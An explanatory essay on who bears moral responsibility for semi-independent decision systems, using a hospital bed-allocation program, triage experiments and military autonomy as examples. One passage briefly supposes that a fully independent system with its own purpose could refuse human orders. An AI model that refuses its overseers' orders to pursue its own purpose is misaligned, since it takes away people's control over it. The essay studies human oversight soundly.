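# Preserving human ethical responsibility in semi-independent decision systems

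## Semi-independent systems and the conditions of moral responsibility

A semi-independent decision system makes some decisions itself and leaves others to people, who can also step in. Trading software, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and hospital scheduling programs can work this way. Philosophers and engineers have argued for decades about who is morally responsible for what such systems do, because the engineers who write the software, the staff who monitor it and the organisation that buys it each contribute only part of the decision.

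A large hospital might use a program to allot beds at night. The program matches each new patient's diagnosis, infection status and need for monitoring to the empty beds, then sends the assignment to the porters. It handles routine cases, such as sending a man with a broken hip to orthopaedics, without a human decision. Shortly after three one morning, two people need the last bed in the high-dependency unit, where each nurse looks after only a few patients. One is a woman of 79 with pneumonia who has waited in the emergency department since early evening. The other is a man of 45 who has just come out of surgery and is bleeding more than he should. Whoever doesn't get the bed will spend the night on an ordinary ward, where staff check on patients far less often. The program passes both names to the nurse who coordinates beds instead of choosing between them, because this is an ethical conflict,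 meaning that every available action goes against some relevant value, duty or interest. The software company's engineers are the program's designers, the nurse is its operator, and the hospital, which chose the program and set the terms of its use, is its owner.

Some hospitals already run similar programs. Staff at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore used to work through more than 300 rules for every admission. According to GovInsider's *Tan Tock Seng Hospital builds “artificial brain” to manage services*, a program now recommends the bed, and two people per shift manage 1,700 beds where at least four did before. With so few staff, each recommendation can get little attention. In *Developing and Evaluating An Automated Bed Assignment Algorithm in A Tertiary Hospital*, Oh, Ng and Zeng (2023) surveyed staff who used a similar program. They found that 80% felt it could reduce human error,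 and half felt it saved them between thirty minutes and two hours a shift.

Those programs only make recommendations. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation closer to the night-time example, in which ambulance nurses triaged patients during an imagined pandemic alongside a software agent. In one design, the agent places ordinary patients itself, but when two patients need intensive care and only one bed is free, it hands both to the nurse.

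### Degrees of independence

A system is independent to the extent that it selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. *Independent Agents and Ethics* (Kavathatzopoulos, 2014) sorts systems into three classes, mainly to identify what support human judgement needs in each. In a non-independent system, such as a program that uses a fixed table to assign patients to wards by diagnosis, people decide in detail how the system will operate. A semi-independent system acts by itself in some cases and informs its operators of possible ethical conflicts so that they can decide what to do. A fully independent system would make choices to serve an interest of its own.

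Kavathatzopoulos reaches that last, very demanding definition of an independent agent by elimination. He rules out good results as the criterion because the weather also has good and bad results, and the ability to choose because even a simple relay switches between alternatives. He also rules out freedom from human control, because people build every system for some purpose and do not want to lose control of it. This leaves an ultimate purpose, something like an emotion, that drives the decision from within. He concedes that nobody may ever build a system that has one. By his standard, a missile that picks its own target is still not fully independent, although many engineers and diplomats would call it fully autonomous.

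The line between non-independent and semi-independent systems is less sharp. Under Kavathatzopoulos's definition, a non-independent system can act on criteria that its designers programmed in advance. It can even include a tool that presents unforeseen cases to the operators, which is most of what he requires of a semi-independent system. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) similarly ranks systems by moral capacity. Tools only embody their engineers' values, assistants adjust their behaviour through hard-wired ethical rules, and artificial moral agents can reflect on their own conduct and argue about it.

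Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meaningful human control* that all such ladders leave out context and differences of function because they use a single ordered scale. The bed program, for example, is highly independent when it places hip patients but has no independence in assigning the last high-dependency bed. It is safer to assess independence separately for each kind of decision.

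### Approving and vetoing

A person can have two different kinds of control over an action that a system proposes. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), which reports a forum talk by Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, describes both for uncrewed vehicles. Under "management by consent", the system reaches a decision and waits for the operator's approval. Under "management by exemption", it begins to carry out the decision, and the operator may override it.

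Approval and veto have different effects when the operator does nothing. Suppose the nurse spends ten minutes helping with a cardiac arrest. If the program needs her approval to place patients, they will still be waiting when she comes back, whereas if she has only a veto, they will already be in their beds. Requiring approval therefore protects her say but causes delay, which can also harm people. In the simulation by van der Waa and colleagues, patients' health deteriorated while they waited for a decision. A veto is quick, but it requires the operator to act against something already under way. Ito remarked that overriding a machine and then turning out to be wrong is a huge risk. If the nurse stops a good placement, she alone is wrong, but if she lets a bad one through, the program was wrong too.

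A pause before the system acts does not by itself give supervisors a veto. In another of their designs, van der Waa and colleagues had the agent make every triage decision, including the moral ones, after waiting a fixed time per patient. Supervisors could influence the agent mainly by correcting its model of human values before the next round. In the hospital example, the nurse does have a veto over routine placements. The program proposes nothing for the last high-dependency bed, so she makes that choice herself.

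### Two conditions for holding someone responsible

Most philosophers hold that a person must meet two conditions to be morally responsible for an outcome, and so open to blame or praise. The causal condition is that they had enough control to affect the outcome. On one standard reading, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this means that they could have done otherwise. The epistemic condition is that they understood enough of what was going on. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both conditions to Aristotle, who held that an action must have its origin in the agent and that the agent must not be ignorant of what they are doing.

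The causal condition fails when nothing the nurse does can change where a patient goes. Suppose the program starts a transfer and allows two minutes for a veto, which she spends on the cardiac arrest. She was on duty and her name is in the log, but she had no influence on the result. Coeckelbergh gives a military parallel in which armed forces automate missile defence because people react too slowly, and a human supervisor is just as slow.

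Even when there is time to intervene, an organisation may have nobody able to override a system. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a nurse who spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override an AI scheduling system, finds nobody, and works the shift she had asked not to work. She is a composite based on the experiences of real nurses, and Wells and Park work for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry. Her story illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

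A person can have full control over a system's decision without understanding enough to judge it. Suppose a nurse lets a routine transfer to a surgical ward go ahead. She has plenty of time and could stop it with one click, but she cannot see that two of the ward's nurses have gone home sick. *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management* calls an empty bed in a central system "only a possible placement" because the ward's ability to take a patient safely depends on nursing cover, skill mix and local support at that hour.

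The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to examine what a person must know to be blameworthy. John presses a button on a wall, a treadmill starts, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. For John to deserve blame, it seems that he must have been aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and some alternative. The nurse knew that she was letting a transfer go ahead and that she could refuse, but she did not know that it put the patient in danger. Philosophers dispute the requirement about alternatives, and some argue that a person can be blameworthy even while believing that they had no other option. The requirement still matters for screen design, because a display with one bed and one "OK" button can leave an operator unaware of alternatives that are all still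 open.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. If John ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would blame him for his ignorance and therefore for the broken arm. The same applies to the nurse if her training covered the program's failure to account for staffing and she stopped checking the rosters anyway. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses a harder case from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a human-resources executive, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring system that is biased against Black women. He has good grounds to believe that the system is not biased, and he has no access to its reasoning. Although Herbert makes the final decision, Kozlovski agrees with Baum and colleagues that he is not directly accountable for the discrimination, because he was in no position to know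 that he was discriminating.

The two conditions can also conflict. Information added to the screen to improve the operator's understanding takes time to read, and the operator needs time to exercise control. Van der Waa and colleagues worry that people using their design may feel in control because they can take decisions back from the agent, yet lack the time to do so accurately. If no designer, operator or owner satisfies both conditions, some philosophers say there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm the system causes.

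### Tracking and tracing

The causal and epistemic conditions are tests of a person, whereas meaningful human control is a test of the whole arrangement of people and system. The term comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) defined it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and most later work starts from their definition. They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

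The first half of the definition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. In routine cases, the bed program tracks the right reasons if a patient moves up the queue when their condition worsens, but not when the only change is a more senior consultant.

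Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Its good results hid the fact that it tracked the wrong property, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A bed-allocation program that learned from past allocations could go wrong in the same way if the wards whose staff complained loudest had usually got their patients in first.

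Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to some relevant humans, who may be designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator. A program that follows the hospital's written policy against the nurse's judgement may therefore count as under meaningful human control, even though the nurse does not have that control.

Tracing, the other half, requires at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them to account for those effects. A hospital would meet this condition if a senior nurse had tested the program before its launch, knew that it had no data on staffing levels, had the authority to switch it off, and accepted that complaints about placements would come to her.

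The condition fails when an organisation divides work so that no single person both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for judging its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, although nobody intends harm. Appointing someone to take the blame would not fix this because, as Kozlovski explains, the responsible person also needs suitable training and a system designed to let them act on their responsibility.

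The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* counted 17 mentions of the tracing condition and 12 of the tracking condition in the literature it sampled, but found no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Satisfying both conditions also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The attack satisfies both conditions, which is exactly why the commander is guilty.

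A further limit applies to the case at three in the morning. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to establish that one option is better than another, or even that the two are equally good. The woman has waited for hours, the man may get worse faster, and it is not obvious that any common measure settles whose claim is stronger. If none does, a system could respond to every relevant reason and still have no answer. Someone would still have to choose, and the question becomes how they do it.

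### Heteronomous and autonomous moral thinking

The word "autonomy" can cause confusion here because it has two unrelated uses. Engineers call a vehicle autonomous when it acts without a person deciding each action, which is independence in the sense above. Kavathatzopoulos uses "autonomous thinking" to mean a quality of moral reasoning. This quality can decline as a system becomes more independent. As the program decides more placements without the nurse, it may become easier for her to stop thinking about them.

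Kavathatzopoulos takes the idea from two psychologists, Jean Piaget, who wrote on the moral judgement of children, and Lawrence Kohlberg, who worked on moral development and education. In his reading, people who face a moral problem think somewhere along a line from heteronomy to autonomy. People who think heteronomously answer by reflex, by fixed rule or by deference to authority, and do not question their first thought. For example, a nurse might give the man the bed because the young always come first, give it to the woman because the sight of her on a trolley is unbearable, or give it to whichever patient the program listed first.

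Autonomous thinking is a systematic and self-critical weighing of everyone's interests, duties and feelings, and of all the possible courses of action. A nurse thinking this way would ask what each patient stands to lose and what she owes to someone who has waited nine hours. She would look for a third option, perhaps a patient in the unit who could safely leave it. She would also ask why her first impulse leaned the way it did. She might still choose the same patient as one of the reflexive nurses. The distinction between autonomy and heteronomy bears directly on responsibility, because Kavathatzopoulos counts lacking a sense of personal responsibility, both for one's thinking and for its consequences, among the marks of heteronomy.

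He regards autonomy as a fragile skill. It needs plenty of time and the right conditions, and people who are capable of it often fall back on habit or emotion. He also reports that training improves it in real life, although the research he cites for this is his own.

He defines ethics by how a choice is made. Rain can ruin a harvest, but nobody calls it immoral because rain has no choice, so he reasons that ethics must concern choice. Since machines also choose, in some thin sense, he looks to the way the choice comes about: "The focus here is on how, not on what". He finds support in the Socratic dialogue, where the philosopher supplies no answer and tries to get the other person to think properly. He adds that good arguments always exist for opposite moral positions, which makes the content of an answer useless as a test.

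The weather argument shows only that a bad result is not enough to make something a moral matter. His position also requires that results stop counting once somebody has chosen, which the argument does not show.

The main objection to the view that ethics lies in the process is that a careful process can still reach a terrible answer. A hospital committee could meet for weeks, hear everyone, examine its own motives, and conclude that no patient over 75 should ever get a high-dependency bed. On this view, the committee seems to have behaved impeccably.

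Kavathatzopoulos can reply that his method requires attention to the interests and feelings of all stakeholders, and that a committee with such a rule probably skipped this step by not truly considering the 79-year-old with pneumonia. He also doesn't claim that all answers are equally good. In his account of Socrates, clearing away false ideas "opens up for the right solution", which implies that there is one. Finally, he can ask which standard of right content the critic would use instead, since people dispute all of them.

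This reply deals with many terrible answers, but "consider everyone affected" is itself a substantive moral commitment, and someone still has to decide who counts as affected. Disputed standards make content hard to judge, but that does not show that a good process is enough. His view better explains what it takes to own a decision than what makes the decision right. A nurse who weighs everything carefully can still choose wrongly, but she is answerable for that choice in a way that a nurse who clicked on the top name without thinking is not.

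A practical doubt is that a rule applied by reflex will often do better than rushed reflection, which is why hospitals write triage rules for tired staff to follow. Kavathatzopoulos can accept this because he allows people to do the autonomous thinking in advance, with designers carefully working out the criteria and building them into the system. The placement of the man with the broken hip then rests on deliberation that somebody carried out months earlier, but that deliberation did not settle the case of the two patients and the single bed.

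## How support for ethical judgement changes as systems become more independent

The nurse has to do her own moral thinking about the last high-dependency bed, and the help she needs depends on how much the program decides without her. Kavathatzopoulos shows this relationship in a table with his three degrees of independence as columns and, as rows, four situations in which people search for an ethical answer or apply an existing one. Each cell names the focus of training and support for ethical competence, which combines the skill of autonomous moral thinking with the group procedures that let people use it.

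| Situation | Non-independent system | Semi-independent system | Fully independent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person searches openly | People's thinking skills | Everyone's thinking skills; design of a communication system | Thinking skills of people and machines |
| A group searches openly | Thinking skills and group processes | Thinking and group skills; design of a communication system | Thinking and group skills of people and machines; negotiation |
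| Someone gives or receives instructions | Thinking skills or group processes | Thinking skills or group processes; rules for communication | Thinking skills or group processes for all; strategic and democratic dialogue |
| Someone gives or receives answers or orders | Thinking skills or group processes | Thinking skills or group processes; redesign of communication | Thinking skills or group processes for all; risk of conflict |

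Kavathatzopoulos explains the columns but says little about the rows, which the hospital example can illustrate. In an open search by one person, the nurse has no answer yet and works one out alone. In a group search, the hospital's ethics committee discusses how to share out scarce beds. An instruction is a guideline from the committee, such as "consider who may deteriorate fastest", which the nurse still has to interpret. An order is a manager's phone call telling the nurse to give the man the bed.

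For a non-independent system, all four cells contain only human abilities. People decide in detail how such a system will operate, so the hospital trains them to question their first thoughts and runs its meetings so that a junior nurse can contradict a consultant. Even someone who only receives orders needs support for ethical thinking, because obeying without question is heteronomous thinking, and the nurse may know something that the manager does not, such as that the woman's oxygen level has just dropped.

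People need the same skills for a semi-independent system, with added requirements for communication. The nurse no longer sees every case, so she can only think about the ones that reach her. Kavathatzopoulos therefore wants designers to build in a further system that alerts operators to possible ethical conflicts. It needs an information layer, which gathers and structures facts to recognise a conflict, and a communication layer, which reports it to the operator. The way the conflict is presented must "block heteronomy and promote autonomy" in the operator's thinking.

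What the designers add depends on the situation. They have to design the channel while people are still searching for an answer. Once instructions exist, the channel also needs rules. In the hospital, these might cover which conflicts go to the nurse, which go to a doctor, and how long the program waits for a reply. For answers and orders, Kavathatzopoulos calls for a redesign of communication but does not explain it. He may mean that a message reading "Assign bed to patient B" encourages obedience, so designers should rewrite it to present the conflict instead of the answer. Or he may mean that a new order from management changes which conflicts the program should report. The first reading fits the rest of his paper better.

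For a fully independent system, the training extends to the machine. People would have to negotiate with it and include it in democratic discussion. Giving it orders could lead to conflict, because people build systems for their own purposes and want to stay in control, while a system with its own purpose could refuse.

### Where the scheme breaks down

The cells for non-independent systems leave out a tool that Kavathatzopoulos says designers may build into these systems for unforeseen cases. The tool presents information to operators in a way that encourages autonomous thinking, so it is almost the same as the communication system he assigns to semi-independent systems.

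A decision system needs a communication system whenever it may meet a case that its designers did not settle and somebody still has time to act on a warning. A hospital can apply this test without first deciding whether its program is non-independent or semi-independent. A semi-independent system acts alone between warnings, but even a non-independent one, such as a fixed table of diagnoses and wards, can place hundreds of patients without its operators deciding each case.

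The requirement that a fully independent system have something like an emotion is a bigger problem. Kavathatzopoulos argues that decision-making loses its meaning without emotion, citing neuroscience that includes a study of economic choices by people with prefrontal cortex damage. This evidence suggests that people decide badly when brain injury cuts their reasoning off from their emotions, but not that a machine built differently needs emotions to act alone.

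Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) also hold that emotion matters to morality, but they see this as a reason to leave moral decisions to people. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, they argue that machines cannot perform moral tasks as people do, partly because machines cannot appreciate the emotional impact of a decision.

Other classifications consider what people do while the system runs, rather than emotion. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a scale for surgical robots from no autonomy (level 0) to operation without human supervision (level 5). *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) uses the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once somebody has activated it.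 This definition doesn't require emotion, so a missile-defence gun can meet it.

Kavathatzopoulos's definition leaves the table without a column for an important group of machines that make every decision once they are running, including the moral ones. They do not count as fully independent because they have no purpose of their own, and the semi-independent column does not suit them either, because it assumes an operator who receives a warning and decides. An alternative is to describe who does each moral task instead of classifying whole machines. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020) proposed doing this with "team design patterns", which are reusable descriptions of how people and machines divide their work.

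### Three ways to share the decisions

Van der Waa and colleagues used such patterns to design three triage teams, each with one person and one software agent. In the advice-only design, the agent recommends where a patient should go, estimates the chances of survival for each option and explains its advice. The person makes every decision. The agent needs no model of moral values because it learns from other people's decisions. However, its advice can bias the person without their noticing, and it does not reduce their workload. Someone under pressure may also ignore the explanations that could expose bad advice. The design cannot work where decisions must be made faster than people can react.

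The hand-over design, which van der Waa and colleagues call dynamic task allocation, divides decisions between the person and the agent as the bed program does, and the person can change the division at any time. The agent needs a good enough model of human values to recognise a moral decision, but not to settle one. For example, it has to detect that giving the last bed to one patient may mean that another dies, but it does not have to decide whose life comes first. If the model is poor, the agent will keep moral decisions that it cannot handle, and if its explanations are also poor, the person will not notice.

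In the supervised-autonomy design, the agent makes every decision. People state their values beforehand, watch the agent work, and correct its model of their values afterwards. That model must be rich enough to resolve dilemmas as well as recognise them, and the moral quality of the result depends entirely on it. Because the agent works so fast, people can follow only a few of its decisions, and an error can harm patients long before the next correction.

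In Kavathatzopoulos's terms, the advice-only agent is a non-independent system with a support tool, but this tool recommends answers, which his is not supposed to do. The hand-over agent is semi-independent, and his table has no column for the supervised agent.

People can also recognise moral cases themselves. In their 2023 chapter, Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a surveillance drone that flies low over an area by itself while an operator watches. If civilians appear, the operator takes over and decides whether a thorough search matters more than the civilians' privacy. The drone needs no knowledge of values, but the operator has the dull job of watching for something that may never happen.

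### A triage experiment

Van der Waa and colleagues tested their three designs in the Netherlands in November 2020 with seven health care professionals recruited through personal and professional networks. They call the participants ambulance nurses in the paper's introduction, but report in the methods section that four had volunteered in triage, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each participant had an individual session of about two hours.

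The participants read a pandemic scenario and triage guidelines adapted from Dutch ones. They then sent simulated patients to intensive care, to a general ward or home, under time pressure and with too few beds. The rounds came in the same order for everyone. Participants triaged sixteen patients without an agent, then worked with the advice-only agent, the hand-over agent and finally the supervised agent. Technical problems kept one person out of the hand-over round.

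All the agents followed simple rules. In the last two rounds, the agent scored patients partly by each participant's stated priorities. If two patients tied for one bed, the hand-over agent passed both to the participant, while the supervised agent gave the bed to the first patient. The participants thought aloud and filled in short questionnaires, which the researchers used to guide interviews. They rated the scenario's realism at about 76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

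Participants felt most in control when the system only gave advice. They said they had coped with the time pressure and that their decisions matched both the guidelines and their own values. Three preferred this design outright, and two more wanted to combine it with the hand-over design.

Yet many participants took advice that differed from their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. They thought it represented what doctors in general would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had derived the advice from the choices of ten non-experts, who had assigned care without any limit on beds. The participants felt in control while deferring to what they wrongly believed was medical opinion, so feeling in control is poor evidence of autonomous thinking.

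The participants felt less secure in their control during the hand-over round. They valued the option to overrule the agent's division of work, but most struggled to keep an overview. Some felt that they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because the agent could fill beds that their patients needed. This competition for beds complicates any plan to separate routine decisions from moral ones. Each routine placement uses up a bed, so an agent that makes only routine placements can still create a moral dilemma. In the hospital example, the program's earlier placements may be why only one high-dependency bed is left at three in the morning.

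Some participants dealt with the pressure by trusting the agent. Two skipped its explanations when leaving patients with it because reading them took too long. One deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would receive care sooner, which is reasonable if its decisions are good.

All seven participants found supervised autonomy uncomfortable. Six liked it least, and the seventh would accept it only with the power to overrule the agent. Although they had supplied the agent's priorities themselves, none of them felt that this gave them control. Some recognised their values in its choices, but one participant who understood the agent's reasoning still did not always agree with its decisions.

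Participants' sense of responsibility followed a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged 4.58 with advice only and 4.16 in the hand-over round. The paper gives no average for supervised autonomy but reports that participants felt least responsible in that round. They felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's, even though the researchers had told them that they were responsible for its behaviour and should therefore be critical. Assigning responsibility to supervisors may therefore do little to make them feel responsible, and supervisors who do not feel responsible have less reason to supervise closely.

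The participants hardly used the explanations during the task, mainly because of time pressure, but in interviews afterwards they all called explanations useful. Several wanted pictures instead of text. Participants usually opened an explanation because the agent had disagreed with them, a habit that is a poor safeguard when the person and the agent make the same mistake. In the supervised round, two participants found the pace uncomfortably fast and seldom read the explanations. One of them said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

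The experiment was qualitative and exploratory, and it cannot show that any design makes people feel more or less responsible. Seven people are too few to support a comparison between averages of 4.58 and 4.16. The designs were always tested in the same order, with supervised autonomy last, so their effects cannot be separated from those of practice and fatigue. The agents differed in their sources as well as their independence, since one drew on strangers' choices and the others on the participant's own answers. The paper reports that five participants in the hand-over round felt a high workload and two did not, although only six people completed it. The interviews are still good evidence of how each design can go wrong for experienced people, and the researchers presented them as a basis for improving the designs.

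The same team then ran another pandemic triage experiment (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025), which measured control in three ways instead of relying on interviews. According to Longo's summary in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), the results suggest that advice and delegation preserve people's engagement and compliance with ethical guidelines better than autonomous triage does. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) likewise recommend involving people more when an agent allocates moral decisions, and explaining the potential consequences.

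### Deciding before the system starts

Involving people more does not help when there is no time to consult them. Van Diggelen and colleagues (in the chapter on military teams) list three reasons armed forces want machines that act without an operator: a radio link may fail, events may move too fast for people, or there may be too many machines for the available staff. In these conditions, people have to make the moral decision when they set the system up.

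The chapter distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control gives people time to think, which they may not have in real time, but their information is less accurate the further ahead they decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. For example, the surveillance drone's operator could decide before the flight that the drone must never fly low over civilians, and the drone would then only carry out that decision.

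The hospital could do the same for nights when the program cannot reach the nurse. Its ethics committee might decide that if nobody answers within ten minutes, the last bed goes to the patient with the higher risk of dying before morning. The committee can spend an afternoon on the rule and hear from surgeons and geriatricians, but it cannot know that the woman has already waited nine hours, or that someone in the unit is well enough to leave.

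This complicates the progression in Kavathatzopoulos's table. A system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene seems further along the scale than the bed program, yet the support it needs is closest to what he describes for non-independent systems. Designers and owners have to do all the ethical thinking before the system runs, so support for human judgement has to go into their discussions at that stage.

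It is sometimes hard to tell whether a machine is only carrying out an earlier decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a guided torpedo does not make a moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision when they launched it. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an uncrewed vessel with orders to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. The more room a machine has to interpret its instructions, the less the people who wrote them have decided. For example, "Give the bed to the patient at higher risk" leaves a program a great deal of room for interpretation unless the hospital specifies a risk score.

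Devitt proposes a formal document for prior control, the "advance control directive", which a commander signs before an autonomous system is deployed. It states what the system may do while people cannot intervene. Devitt modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they later become unable to decide. Devitt's outline includes the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions and missions it is fit for, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the lines of responsibility, and the records the system must keep for later review.

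A signature alone would not make the commander responsible. Devitt compares the signature to a patient's consent, which is invalid if doctors withhold relevant facts. Commanders would therefore rehearse the system's decisions in simulations run at a speed that suits human thought. Simulators would slow down a defence against cyberattacks so that commanders could work through each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that they did not lose concentration. This applies Kavathatzopoulos's demand for time and good conditions to people who will not be present when the system acts.

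The obvious objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Devitt takes this seriously and cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held in advance rarely go deep enough to cover what happens later. Military plans have the same weakness. In the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green. Eight soldiers who tried a robot team in virtual reality for van Diggelen and colleagues also said that missions seldom go entirely to plan.

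Devitt replies that people can restrict an autonomous system to functions they can plan for, and that the system will not depart from the agreement. The reply is strongest in narrow settings. Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system, can fire by itself, but navies use that mode only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less harmful. In a busy hospital, the same inflexibility is a weakness, because the program will follow its rule even in a case that would have made the committee change the rule.

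Stopping the system whenever something unexpected happens does not solve the problem, because failing to act can also harm people. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help people on a stranded ship if doing so would reveal its position. In the hospital, a program that waits for the nurse leaves both patients without the bed. Whoever writes the directive has to decide what the system should do when no instruction fits, and is responsible for the consequences of that decision.

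The comparison with medicine is also limited because a patient who signs a care directive makes a choice about her own body, whereas a commander or hospital committee decides what will happen to other people. Devitt points out that commanders still risk blame and lasting psychological harm. That risk gives them a reason to take care, but not the authority that a patient has over her own treatment. A directive about what happens to other people needs some other justification, such as a fair procedure in which those people have a say.

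### Changing class from task to task

A system can act on some decisions that people made in advance and leave others for people to make. Longo's November 2026 report reviews the literature on drone swarms that work with human operators after disasters, but does not test a working swarm. It comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch project developing teams of drones and operators for military and emergency use. In one division of labour that Longo describes, the swarm searches, maps and detects hazards by itself, while people keep the authority to judge rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders, uses that affect privacy, and exceptional cases.

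The Aerial Remote Triage System, which Longo also discusses, combines both kinds of decision in one assessment. Its protocol uses drones to check casualties for major bleeding, the ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life. People chose that order of priority, which is a moral decision, before any drone took off. The protocol also has a "violet" category for cases where it would be unethical to classify someone as dead remotely. By Kavathatzopoulos's definitions, the system looks non-independent when it applies the fixed priorities and semi-independent when it refers a possible death to a person.

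The right degree of independence can also depend on where and how people use a system. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that human control is a matter of degree and varies with the context and the abilities of the people and machines available. Calvert describes a way to turn this idea into if-then rules, which other researchers proposed for weapons. The "if" part specifies the mission, its location and how the system will carry it out, and the "then" part specifies the control people must have. This control might mean confining the system to a limited area of operation, giving a person control of every critical event, or having people monitor the system constantly and intervene when necessary.

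The bed program could follow similar rules. If a ward has several free beds and a patient's needs are routine, the program assigns a bed and the nurse can veto it. If two patients need the last bed, the nurse decides. If the nurse does not answer, the committee's rule applies. The program would then belong to different classes within an hour, so the hospital would have to consult Kavathatzopoulos's table separately for each kind of decision.

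Some systems adjust their independence to the operator's state. In the adaptive systems Longo reviews, software estimates a person's workload or fatigue from measurements such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and moves tasks to the machine when the person seems overloaded. This could have helped the participants in the triage experiment who could not keep an overview. But hard moral cases are often the ones that overload people, so a system that takes over at those moments would deprive operators of the practice that builds judgement, an effect Longo calls moral deskilling, while still leaving them responsible for the results.

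The operator may also not understand why the change happened. Longo warns that such software can misread people whose attention or senses work in unusual ways, and that employers could reuse the measurements to judge staff. He recommends that operators be able to see when and why the machine's independence changes, and be able to contest or override the change. Returning control to a person can be just as harmful. Van Diggelen and colleagues, writing on military teams, give the example of an autonomous car that unexpectedly returns control to its driver in a difficult situation on the highway, leaving the driver too little time to understand what is happening.

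*What to Automate, When, and Why?*, a paper on crisis management, notes that there is still little guidance for teams of people and AI on what to automate, when and to what degree. Yet choosing the rule that moves decisions between the machine and the operator is itself a moral decision, and operators are often not the ones who make it. If the hospital lets the program settle ties whenever the nurse is busy, she may find that the woman is on an ordinary ward because of a setting somebody else chose months before.

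## How moral responsibility is divided among designers, operators and owners

Suppose the nurse gives the last high-dependency bed to the woman with pneumonia, and the man who has just had surgery dies on an ordinary ward because nobody notices in time how much blood he is losing. His family asks who is responsible. The nurse chose between the two patients. But the program had filled the other beds in the unit, its engineers had decided what her screen would show, and the hospital had decided how many staff would work that night. The family's question is hard to answer partly because people use the word "responsible" in several senses.

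### Four senses of "responsible"

In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four senses of responsibility, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they were one of its causes, even a minor one. Their conduct counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to bring the outcome about. The nurse's choice passes this test, and so does the thin staffing on the ordinary ward. Machines and storms can also be causes, so causal responsibility alone implies no blame. People often take the word "cause" to imply blame anyway, which is why NHS England has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use it.

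Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, so the nurse has it before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues say that an assigned duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. If the hospital expects the nurse to check every placement within two minutes and also to help with cardiac arrests, the first duty is not achievable and conflicts with the second. Anyone who later says that she neglected her duty should first consider the responsibility of whoever wrote it.

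Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negligence claim succeeds only if someone owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. A person or company can be liable without being to blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, and some regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind.

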